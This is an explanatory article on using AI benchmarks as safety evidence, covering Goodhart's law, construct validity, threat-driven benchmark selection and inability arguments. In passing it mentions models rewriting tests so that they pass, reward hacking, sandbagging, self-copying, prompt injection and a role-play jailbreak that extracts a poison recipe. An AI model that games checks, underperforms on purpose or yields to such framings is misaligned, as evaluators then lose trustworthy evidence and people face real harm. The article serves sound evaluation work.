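# Benchmark sets as AI safety evidence, and how optimising for the scores weakens them

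## Benchmarks, safety evidence and Goodhart's law

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule and a procedure for running them. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model and publish the scores when they release it. Regulators have also adopted them. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, expect benchmarks to be fundamental to how the European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Benchmarks, which researchers made for comparing models, thus also serve as evidence about whether a model is safe.

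### The parts of a benchmark

Most benchmarks have four parts: items, an answer key or grader, a harness and a metric. An item pairs an input with the output that counts as correct. The harness is the software that presents the test to a model, gives it any tools it needs and collects its answers. The metric turns the results into a number.

Suppose a biology benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions, and one asks which enzyme seals the gaps between neighbouring fragments of DNA: (A) helicase, (B) ligase, (C) primase or (D) polymerase. The correct answer in the key is B. The harness puts the question into a template, adds an instruction to finish with a single letter, and sends the text to the model with settings such as the maximum reply length. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and ends with "B". A short routine extracts the last letter, compares it with the key and records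 a 1. If the reply had ended "so it must be ligase", the routine might have found no letter and recorded a 0 for a correct answer.

The metric here is the share of items scored 1. A model that gets 150 of the 200 items right scores 75%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The standard error of that score is the square root of (0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so there is little reason to rank a second model that scores 78% above the first.

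Many tasks have no single right answer. For these, evaluators write a rubric, a list of what a good reply must contain, and often give the marking to another language model. The grader then becomes a possible source of error in its own right. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* guide for outside evaluators, advises checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. (The Network, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, among them the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union.)

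The prompt matters as much as the grading. The Network advises keeping the grading constant across models in every case, but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly show little about its ability. Using prompts, tools and tuning to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. A score therefore describes a model together with a particular harness and amount of elicitation effort.

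### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Safety evaluators run three kinds of tests, which these examples from computer security illustrate. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. Evaluators set up a server with a known flaw and count how often the model writes code that breaks in. A propensity evaluation tests how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. Evaluators might assign a programming job whose automatic checks no honest solution can pass, and record how often the model quietly rewrites the checks instead of reporting the problem. A safeguard evaluation tests the protections around a model. Evaluators ask the public version for break-in code, sometimes openly and sometimes in disguised form, and count how many requests succeed.

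Mistaking one kind of result for another easily leads to the wrong conclusion. A model that refuses every request for break-in code has passed a safeguard test, but it may still be able to write the code, and an attacker who gets past the refusals will find out whether it can. Evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of a capability may therefore rework their prompts over successive runs to reduce refusals, as the International Network describes.

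A higher score does not always mean a better model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 beats GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, but it may do worse in a safety assessment because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not.

### Assurance and construct validity

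Assurance means giving justified confidence, through evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Benchmark scores can supply part of the evidence but not the argument, which safety engineers often set out in a written safety case. A developer who cites a low score on a hacking test to justify releasing a model must argue at least that the score reflects a lack of hacking ability and that a model without that ability will not help people break into real systems.

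The first inference depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. A multiple-choice benchmark about computer attacks may be a good measure of what a model can recall about them, but it is a much weaker measure of whether the model can carry one out across dozens of steps on an unfamiliar network. Because the same test can be valid for one claim and poor for another, the International Network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything, state what the definition leaves out, and measure component skills separately. The guide also warns that automating tests favours properties that a machine can easily score over the ones that evaluators care about.

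The second inference depends on external validity, which is whether test results carry over to real conditions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. External validity is hard to demonstrate. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied on simple pass-or-fail proportions, which don't account for how often each kind of request occurs in practice. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

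Their proposed correction for frequency is a small piece of arithmetic. Multiply the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the benchmark's self-harm requests and 95.1% of its hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and hateful ones 0.14%. Multiplying these shares by the proportion of requests not refused gives about 11 unrefused self-harm requests per million queries and about 69 hateful ones, a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal rates. This estimate assumes that the benchmark requests resemble the ones people send, and it doesn't account for how much harm each answer does.

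### Why evaluators use several benchmarks

No single test covers hacking, biology, autonomous research and honesty, and a low score in one area gives no reassurance about the others. Even within one area, a single benchmark reflects its writers' favourite question format, their idea of difficulty and their mistakes in the answer key. Evaluators therefore assemble a set of benchmarks across several capability areas and choose the ones relevant to the claim they are assessing. Such a set can be called a "benchmark menu", though this is not a standard term in the field.

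The International Network suggests that most evaluators start by surveying public benchmarks and writing down what they expect each one to measure and how that relates to their objective. They then drop the tests that are too easy or too hard to tell models apart. The Network also recommends combining automated tests with other methods, such as expert assessment and studies of whether a model helps people do a task better than an internet search would.

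Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they examined, or 81%, tested only predefined, known risks, usually with fixed prompts. An evaluator who runs many such tests can gather a lot of evidence about anticipated failures but almost none about others.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

A well-chosen test can also lose its value once people act on its results. Economists and social scientists described this problem decades before anyone ranked language models.

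Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money people in the United Kingdom would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relationship held. In 1972 and 1973, after the limits were abolished, broad money (a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied, and the equation failed within a couple of years of its estimation. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of the failure to the change of regime itself, which made banks compete so hard for deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. The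 equation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not made its main gauge, stayed stable. Goodhart noticed that in other countries, too, the definition of money that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen to watch.

Goodhart stated his law in what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, which he republished in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the footnote as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". This is a claim about a correlation, and it can come true without anyone cheating. *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* (Hood and Piotrowska) points out that the word "gaming" does not appear in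 the original formulation.

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell's version of the law, which arguably came first, centres on corruption. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, issued it as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) and published it in a journal as Campbell (1979). As worded in the reprint, Campbell (2011), his law is that the more heavily people use a "quantitative social indicator" to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

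One of Campbell's cases resembles modern AI testing. In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was a better score on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value and distorted the teaching once the score became the goal. He and many others had assumed that using several imperfect indicators together would reduce the problem, but he reported that at least one earlier writer doubted this, and the same doubt applies to sets of AI benchmarks.

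The sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities. She was following *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (Hoskin, 1996), where the wording was "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students as everyone comes to expect one.

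The differences in wording matter for AI. Goodhart's version covers a developer who tunes a model against a test in good faith and finds that the old link between score and ability no longer holds. Campbell's version fits a release or contract that depends on the score, and it adds that the work itself becomes distorted towards whatever the test counts. Strathern's version is the most memorable but the least careful. Goodhart wrote "tend to", while Strathern's "ceases" leaves no room for partial failure, and a score under pressure may still separate a very weak model from a strong one. AI researchers use "Goodharting" to mean raising a measure in ways that do not raise, or that lower, the thing it stands for. Manheim and Garrabrant set out to classify the several distinct ways this can happen.

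In an invented example, a research group publishes a list of 500 harmful requests, and a model's safety score is the share it refuses. The first version of the model refuses 300 and scores 60%. Its developer, who sincerely wants a safer product, trains the next version on the list and on close copies of it. The new version refuses 495 and scores 99%. That score is accurate for those 500 requests, but the model may have learned little more than the list's typical wording. A user then asks for one of the 500 items, a recipe for a poison, as dialogue between two chemists in a thriller, and the model writes it out in full. Yu and colleagues criticise this habit of treating resistance to specific prompts as safety in general.

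## Choosing benchmarks for each capability area

Two public guides explain how to choose benchmarks for an evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published one in July 2026. The other is AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST released the first draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and the Network's guide still links to the January draft.

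Both guides begin with the purpose of the evaluation before turning to benchmarks, and both concentrate on capabilities. The Network's guide leaves out tests of safeguards, propensity evaluations and studies of how much a model helps people, and it refers readers elsewhere for tests of AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps. In a comment on the NIST draft, researchers at Princeton University call accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as an objective and want evaluators to measure reliability as well. Anyone choosing tests for a safety claim therefore has to add steps to the published guidance, starting by identifying the threat.

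### From a threat to a test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. In this example, the person has a biology degree and a small laboratory but no experience with viruses, and wants to grow a dangerous virus that scientists have already described. That person has to obtain materials, follow published methods, notice when a step has gone wrong and correct it.

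The evaluator next looks for the step where a language model would make the most difference. Papers already describe many of the methods, so a model that only repeats them offers little more than a search engine does. Experienced virologists also know things that papers rarely record, such as the likely reasons an experiment failed. The evaluator therefore decides that troubleshooting is the capability to worry about.

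"Troubleshooting" is still too vague to test. A workable definition might be that the model reads an account of a failed virology experiment and identifies the causes and corrections that experienced virologists agree on. This definition excludes obtaining materials, planning a project over months and hands-on lab work.

The Network recommends comparing candidate benchmarks by reading some of the items by hand where possible, and recording whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is related to it, or predicts a real-world outcome. MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, includes biology, but its questions test textbook knowledge, which is only loosely related to troubleshooting. An evaluator who used it would need evidence from experts that textbook knowledge is what the person in the threat model lacks.

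The Virology Capabilities Test is much closer. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published it with other researchers in 2025. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones.

Next, the evaluator needs a human baseline to judge the test's difficulty, because a raw percentage means little by itself. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on this test's questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% in 2025. The test is therefore hard enough to compare models, but it can no longer support a claim that leading models fall short of experts on this kind of question.

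The number of items limits what the evaluator can conclude. The Network recommends a power analysis, which estimates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. For two models that both score near *p*, a common approximation is:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, and the two constants correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If both models score around 50%, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 1,570 questions. With 322 questions, the smallest gap the evaluator can reliably detect is about 11 points. The formula assumes that each model answers a separate sample of questions. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers question by question usually lowers the number needed.

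Careful elicitation further reduces the number of questions available for the final score. Evaluators who adjust prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final score may fit the prompts to those questions. The Network describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests setting aside 2 to 5 items for early experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A quarter of the 322 questions is about 80. At a score of 50%, the standard error doubles from 2.8 points on the full test to 5.6 points on those 80, so the 95% margin of error grows to about ±11 points. The guide adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute size usually matters more. For a test this small, an evaluator might do better to tune the prompts on similar questions from elsewhere and keep most of the 322 for the score.

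Item quality depends partly on variety. If one specialist wrote most of the questions, that person's habits and blind spots affect the whole score. The evaluator also has to consider contamination, because a model that has trained on the questions, or even on their format, may do better than it would on new ones. The virology test's questions are kept off the public web, which lowers this risk but makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer key.

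Evaluators can choose between two otherwise suitable tests by comparing the resources each requires. They need computing time, staff who can interpret the results, and preferably earlier scores from other groups for comparison. For example, if a model they run themselves scores far below its developer's published figure, the cause may be a faulty installation.

The chosen test still leaves out much of the threat. It says nothing about whether the person could obtain the materials or carry out the corrections. Because the statements are supplied, the model only has to recognise good advice, whereas a person in a laboratory would need it to diagnose a problem from an incomplete and perhaps mistaken description. The score also does not reveal whether the public version of the model would refuse to help. Studies of whether a model helps people do a task, known as uplift studies, address some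 of these gaps. On 24 November 2026 NIST's AI centre opened a draft guide to measuring this kind of help for comment, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

### A sample menu

Repeating these steps for other threats produces a list of benchmarks. The list below is an example, since no standard selection exists, and it includes both newly published and older tests.

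Its chemistry test, DualChem, comes from a partnership between NIST's AI centre and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge. The questions have both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a question about making a protein might serve either purpose. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got about half the questions right.

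Several of the conduct tests come from Gray Swan (2026), a security company that launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks in December 2026. It developed 12 of them with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Gray Swan also runs private evaluations for AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps editorial control. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

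| Area | Benchmark | What an item asks | Have top models saturated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions | Break into a deliberately flawed program and recover a hidden string | Yes |
| Biology | Virology Capabilities Test | Pick every correct statement about a laboratory problem | Not shown, but a leading model scored twice the expert average in 2025 |
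| Chemistry | DualChem | Answer a chemistry question that has both harmless and harmful uses | No: the best models score about 67%, FedScoop reports |
| AI research | RE-Bench, from the research organisation METR | Improve a piece of machine-learning work, for example by making training code run faster | It has no fixed ceiling: a score of 1 matches a reference solution, and a model can exceed it |
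| Autonomy | RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute | Carry out one part of self-copying, such as setting up a rented server | Partly: in 2025 the best model passed 50% on 15 of 20 task families, with ten tries per task |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay, from OpenAI | Steer a conversation until another model says a secret word | Hard to tell, because scores depend on which model plays the target |
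| Honesty | TruthfulQA; Gray Swan's reward-hacking test | Answer a question that invites a common falsehood; complete a task whose scoring can be exploited | The five best models exploit the scoring in 0.7% to 9.5% of cases, Gray Swan reports |
| Resistance to misuse | AIR-Bench 2024; Gray Swan's indirect prompt-injection test | Respond to a harmful request; ignore malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document | Nearly, for some requests: Claude 3 Haiku refused 98% about self-harm but 81% about violence or extremism, in figures from Yu and colleagues |

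In cyber offence, biology, chemistry, AI research, autonomy and persuasion, a high score indicates an ability that someone could misuse or that could make a model harder to control. In the misuse row, a high refusal rate is good. The benchmarks in the honesty row measure tendencies, which can change when a developer retrains a model even if its abilities stay the same.

DualChem measures ability by the share of correct answers, and safeguards by the share of risky questions that a model answers at all. Scale found that models usually answered questions even after identifying them as potentially harmful. Contrary to Scale's expectation, models also did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. A score that combines accuracy and caution could therefore look moderate for a model that correctly answers exactly the questions where caution matters.

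The autonomy row shows how much a result depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. The 65% figure suits a threat in which failures do the attacker little harm, such as repeated unnoticed attempts to break into a server, while the 10% figure suits one in which the first failure raises an alarm. The Network asks evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, for example by using an average for typical performance and a worst case for risk. It also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger computing budgets led to higher success rates on cyber tasks. An evaluator choosing a cyber benchmark must therefore also choose a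 computing budget, and should base it on what the attacker in the threat model could afford.

Leading models have saturated Cybench, so it can't show that a new model lacks hacking skills. The table includes it because it may still be useful for checking small or specialised models, or for confirming that the harness works. For leading models, the evaluator needs harder tasks that resemble the threat more closely, such as moving through an unfamiliar network over many steps.

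The persuasion test is the weakest proxy for the threat it is meant to measure. A model that can trick another model into outputting a word may not be especially good at changing a voter's mind or talking a pensioner out of their savings. Studies with people come much closer to those outcomes, but they take longer and need their own ethical safeguards.

### What existing benchmarks cover

Well-known public benchmarks cover some areas far more than others. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured this coverage against the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities relevant to large-scale risks.

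They began with the benchmarks that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google) cited in their public documents. They excluded tests of pure coding and mathematics and chose five benchmarks that were more relevant to the code: MMLU, TruthfulQA, a test of social bias called BBQ, a commonsense test, and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They then added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total.

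Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand, marking every capability and propensity each one tested. The researchers compared labels from three language models with the experts' labels and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched most closely, to label the full collection. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

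It assigned more than 100,000 questions to hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and about 56,000 to discriminatory bias. Only 31 questions tested offensive cyber skills, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 tested autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

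These numbers are limited evidence about the whole field, because none of the six benchmarks specialises in cyber offence or biology. The researchers' survey lists a SecureBio test that OpenAI and Anthropic both used, though that test was not among the six. The study gives good evidence that a developer cannot satisfy the code with popular general benchmarks, but it does not show that specialised tests are missing, and the menu above contains several.

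The figure of 115,700 for MMLU matches the full downloadable dataset, which is mostly auxiliary training questions. The scored test has 14,042. The labelling model also found only 76% of the capability labels that experts had assigned in the sample, so the small counts are uncertain. Even with a few missed questions added, 17 items would be too few to test weapons knowledge adequately.

Some of the coverage is weaker than it appears. Prandi and colleagues report that about 88% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation. They get this figure by adding up the labels for hallucination, bias, the handling of images or sound, misalignment and persuasion, so a question with two of those labels counts twice. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Prandi and colleagues point out that most of the 9,502 questions labelled as testing images or sound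 contain only text, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks that researchers did design for safety and found a different gap: only 2 look for entirely unforeseen behaviour. One of these, LLMArena, puts several models in a shared environment, where problems can arise that no model shows on its own. The reviewers sorted each benchmark by hand according to whether people were aware of the risk it tested and how well they understood it. Of the other benchmarks, 170 use preset triggers for familiar risks and 33 search for new forms of a familiar risk. Some of those 33 use fuzzing, in which software repeatedly alters a prompt until something gets past the model's defences. The remaining 5 test problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety evaluators rarely consider, such as a drop in performance when real data differs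 from the training data.

The reviewers treat their counts as indicative, and the counts give obscure and popular benchmarks equal weight. Part of the imbalance also arises because benchmark authors have to write the items and the scoring rule in advance, so they mostly test failures they can already imagine. Evaluators who want to find unexpected problems therefore also need open-ended methods, such as asking skilled people to probe a model freely. Benchmark authors could more easily state what their tests leave out, but only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) specified the risks they covered.

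Category names can hide gaps too. Yu and colleagues describe research in which prompts that shared the label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play. An evaluator who picks a benchmark by its label may get many examples of one group and almost none of another. Reading a sample of the items is a quick way to check for this.

### The pull towards what a machine can score

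Automatic grading affects which benchmarks evaluators can choose from. Multiple-choice questions cost almost nothing to grade, so a benchmark can include thousands of them and other groups can run it on every new model. The resulting history of scores becomes a reason to keep using the benchmark. A test in which specialists read long answers is too expensive to run as often, so it never builds up the same history. The multiple-choice test can therefore become the usual choice even if nobody believes it measures the risk better.

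Both surveys contain signs of this. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed, predefined data and that 68% test a single exchange with a model. A single exchange is far easier to grade, but a harmful conversation may develop over many requests that each look harmless. In *Bench-2-CoP*, MMLU supplies 88,648 of the questions labelled as tests of hallucination, largely because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. But not knowing a fact is a different failure from confidently inventing one. Checking against an answer key shows only that the model chose the wrong letter, so telling the two failures apart requires reading what the model wrote.

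Using a language model as the grader makes it practical to grade longer answers, but it doesn't remove the problem. Yu and colleagues encountered this in a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health difficulties. Their automatic grader exactly matched an expert's rating on 77% of 30 sampled items. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. The disagreements came mainly from cases where the expert inferred something the teenager had not stated. Noticing unspoken signs of danger is a large part of responding well in this setting, so the grader was least dependable on one of the skills that mattered most.

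The Network therefore advises evaluators to justify using automatic grading for each test. They can have several graders mark the same answers and measure how often the graders agree, although graders that share a blind spot will agree on the same mistakes. They can also use automatic tests to screen models and have people periodically review some of the results. For the virology threat, that could mean running the 322 questions on every new model and then having virologists question the strongest models about failed experiments, without giving the models a list of possible answers. The virologists' time would limit how many models they could examine, and their judgements would be harder for another group to reproduce than a percentage score.

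## What benchmark scores can show in a safety argument

Suppose a new model scores 10% on the virology test, where expert virologists average about 22%. Its developer would like to conclude that the model could not help anyone grow a dangerous virus. Evaluators use the term "rule-out" for inferring from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This inference depends on assumptions that the score cannot establish.

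### The inability argument

Engineers in nuclear power and aviation set out premises of this kind in safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) covers the risk that a model helps people attack computers. It uses an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model cannot do a certain thing even with every safeguard removed. If that argument fails, the developer has to argue that safeguards would contain the model, or that it would reliably behave well despite having the ability. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers mainly relied on inability arguments at the time.

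A simple version has three premises:

1. To cause the harm, a person would need the model to perform a certain task at or above a certain level.
2. The evaluators brought out the best performance that such a person could get from the model.
3. The model scored below that level.

If all three are true, the model lacks the ability that the person would need from it.

Goemans and colleagues begin with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical person without security expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The risk is that the model would raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, a higher tier of attacker. Their template tests for this with two sets of hacking-competition tasks, one for discovering flaws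 and one for exploiting them, each with a threshold score for apprentice-level performance. It also lists "defeaters", or reasons why the evidence might not support a claim.

The template recommends testing at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works if the routes rank in the same order of difficulty for every model, but less well if a model has uneven abilities. Such a model might be poor at breaking into a server but good at writing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords.

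Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline to deal with kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. They acknowledge that harm could outpace the monitoring and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer also cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output.

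### Testing the premises

Experts usually supply the claim that a task is necessary for the harm, and they may be wrong about what holds attackers back. A model that fails every question about troubleshooting might still help someone plan the work or obtain materials. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, gives the example of a model that cannot devise new biological threats but contributes in ways that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, using one to produce ideas and the other to carry them out. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore adds the premise that the red team, the people who search for ways to misuse a model, must be about as good at finding them as the model's users and the model itself.

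Where to draw the line is also uncertain. Evaluators need to know how well each type of attacker performs without the model, but volunteers in a study don't have the motives or practical constraints of real attackers. Many evaluators use expert performance as the line instead. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this assumes the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. A novice who would score 2% on the virology test without help and 15% with a model's help has gained a lot, even though both scores are below the experts' 22%.

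How hard evaluators should work to elicit an ability depends on how capable the attacker is. Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort for unsophisticated attackers, but for capable ones they want evaluators to add tools, build agent software around the model and fine-tune it (train it further) on relevant examples. Evaluators should continue until the model stops making avoidable mistakes and further effort brings little improvement. Even then, a state might have a private collection of software flaws that would be better training material than anything the evaluators have.

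Elicitation can make a large difference to a score. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic reports that an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) achieved more than twice the performance of the standard one on an automated test of AI research. For its biology tests, Anthropic tried several versions of the model from different points in training, including some without safety training, and reported the highest score that any version achieved. This reduces the risk of mistaking a refusal for an inability. A model might still underperform deliberately (sandbagging), and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason not to try too hard to elicit its capabilities.

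Elicitation also improves after release, when many more people experiment with the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for this improvement or treating results as valid for a limited time. *Safety Cases* makes the claim that the model will stay incapable throughout its deployment a separate premise.

Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and they suggest attaching probabilities. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the three premises above, and the premises are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73%. If they are not independent, the chance can be from 70% to 90%. The model may still be harmless if a premise is false, so in the independent case the argument justifies at least 73% confidence in its conclusion, and other evidence can raise that figure.

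### Why a low score shows more than a high one

If a task is necessary for a harm, a model that can't do the task can't help with that step. Being able to do the task isn't enough to cause the harm, which also requires things such as materials, laboratory skill, money and intent. A model that answers every virology question correctly removes one obstacle but may leave the others in place.

A low score on one of Anthropic's biology tests is easier to interpret than a high one. SecureBio wrote the questions, which ask about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a weak proxy for designing new biological weapons. Biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60% on the test. Anthropic expects that a model that did badly could not help with creative weapons design, but it does not know what score would indicate that a model could help.

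Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of new models have a dangerous ability, and that 95% of those models score above the threshold, as do half of the harmless ones. A low score then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%, while a high score raises it only to about 17%. If models improve until 95% of the harmless ones also score above the threshold, the chance stays at 10% whatever the score. The test is then saturated, meaning it no longer helps distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

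Evaluators can set two thresholds for a score. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, a score above 80% as a sign that it can, and anything in between as a reason to gather more evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task and 90% on the SARS coronavirus task, taking the best of five attempts. Anthropic uses each threshold as a reference point for an overall judgement and does not let any single result decide it.

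### Earlier models, bottlenecks and simulations

Developers can compare a new model with an earlier one instead of deciding exactly what level of capability is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than a model that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new one is safe too. If it scores about the same as a model that needed particular safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards.

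The comparison works best when evaluators use the same prompts and harness for both models, because a fault that lowers both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged. General tests of knowledge and coding are also useful, since their scores tend to rise and fall with more specialised abilities. In May, Anthropic (2026) used this kind of reasoning to conclude that Claude Opus 4.8 did not extend the frontier of capability beyond Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model, and that catastrophic risks remained low given its existing protections.

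Any mistake in the judgement about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Small increases can also add up. If each release scores two points more than the last, every comparison looks reassuring, but the eleventh model scores 20 points more than the first. Comparing every model with one fixed reference avoids this drift. A model can also gain a new kind of ability without scoring higher. The Forum suggests that a model that can assist laboratory work in a new way may need thorough testing even if its general scores are lower than the leading models'.

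When a model outperforms all its predecessors, developers can use what the Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. This is an inability argument about a skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as laboratory technique. It is more informative about the threat than a comparison of general scores, but it depends heavily on the experts having identified the right skill.

If a model overcomes every known bottleneck, the developer's remaining option is threat simulation. In biology, that could mean asking novices to attempt a long, harmless stand-in for part of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and comparing their success rates. The developer then doesn't have to assume that any one step is the bottleneck. However, the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to find. These studies are also so expensive that the Forum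 doubts developers can run one for every model, and it suggests using them periodically to assess the overall risk.

### What a run of failures can establish

Imagine that a model attempts 100 hacking tasks and fails them all. Its true success rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result, evaluators look for the value of *p* at which 100 independent failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

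(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

If a model fails all 100 trials of a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have a 37% chance of failing all 100. Yet an attacker who used it for 200 independent attempts of the same difficulty would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

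Trials are often not independent. If evaluators gave the model ten tasks and let it try each ten times, a missing piece of knowledge could make it fail the same task every time. In the extreme case, they would have only ten independent observations, and the upper bound would rise to about 26%. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the sample, so a hundred failures on competition puzzles do not put an upper bound on the model's success rate against a power company's network.

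*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential items similar to them.

Suppose a model attempts each of a test's 100 items ten times, getting 50 items right every time and the other 50 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with almost no uncertainty, because more attempts at the same items would give the same results. Its generalized accuracy is also about 50%, but with a margin of roughly ±10 percentage points, because a different 100 items might have been easier or harder for the model. Reducing that margin would require more items rather than more attempts at the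 same ones.

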